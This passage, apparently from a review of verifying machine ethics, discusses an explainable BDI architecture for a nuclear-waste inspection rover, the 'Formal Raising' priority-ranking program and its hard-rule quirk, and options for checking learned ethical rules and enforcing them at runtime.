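A proof in temporal logic does little to explain to an operator why a robot has just turned round. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design in which a BDI agent makes a robot's main decisions, and a component called the Explainer stores the sensor readings, the beliefs drawn from them and the events that triggered each plan. The design uses a BDI agent partly because tools like AJPF can verify its decisions. The paper also suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can check them against the requirements.

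Luckcuck and colleagues illustrate their design with a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. An operator could ask why it went to one waypoint instead of another, and the Explainer would report that the sensors had detected an obstacle. A safety inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a particular waypoint. The agent would then try out the instruction without moving, and the Explainer would report which condition ruled it out, such as the waypoint being too close to a drum. An inspector could use this to test scenarios that the verifiers had not considered, though each answer would cover only one case. Luckcuck and colleagues leave building the system to future work.

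### Learned components

*Formal Raising*, by Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump, applies ranked properties to AI systems that learn. It starts from a proposal that a language model should acquire values along with its abilities, not afterwards, and suggests using machine-checkable properties throughout.

The part that exists is a small C program that compares actions by counting violations at the highest priority first, much as Ethan does. It reports ties instead of breaking them arbitrarily. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth violates the protection of life (priority 100), and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying above telling the truth without needing an exception for attackers.

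The program also has "hard" rules, which it checks before any priority. Non-discrimination is a hard rule, but the protection of life is not. The program would therefore rank an action that let somebody die above one that saved them by using a discriminatory criterion, even though the protection of life has the highest number in the table. The published example doesn't show this because it sets discrimination against a minor inconvenience. A scenario property could detect this kind of consequence.

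Drechsler and Plump propose turning the program's verdicts into training examples and feedback, but they haven't trained a model this way. They also report no proof about the C program. So far, they have demonstrated only a method of ranking actions, using hand-written descriptions of what each action would violate. They acknowledge that a choice that is correct according to these descriptions can still be wrong in practice if a description is mistaken, for instance if it classes a manipulative message as harmless.

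Dennis and Fisher expect learned ethics to be easier to verify if the agent represents what it has learned explicitly. If an agent learns a ranking from its users but stores it as ordinary rules, AJPF can check those rules like any others. The agent could repeat the check on standard scenarios whenever its ranking changed, and raise an alarm if its users' preferences made it fail one. The task must be small enough to check quickly, because a check that takes 76 hours is no use to an agent whose ranking changes every day.

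If the ethics exists only in a neural network's weights, there are no such rules to check. *Formal Raising* argues that verifying the internals of an arbitrary language model is unrealistic with current techniques. It recommends verifying the parts around the model, such as its use of tools and memory, and connecting those guarantees to the learned parts. A complementary system by Inverardi, Mirandola and colleagues, SLEEC@run.time, evaluates and enforces ethical rules while an autonomous system is operating. A verifier could prove that such a component blocks every action labelled as a breach of confidentiality, but if a language model supplies the labels, only testing can estimate how often it misses a breach.
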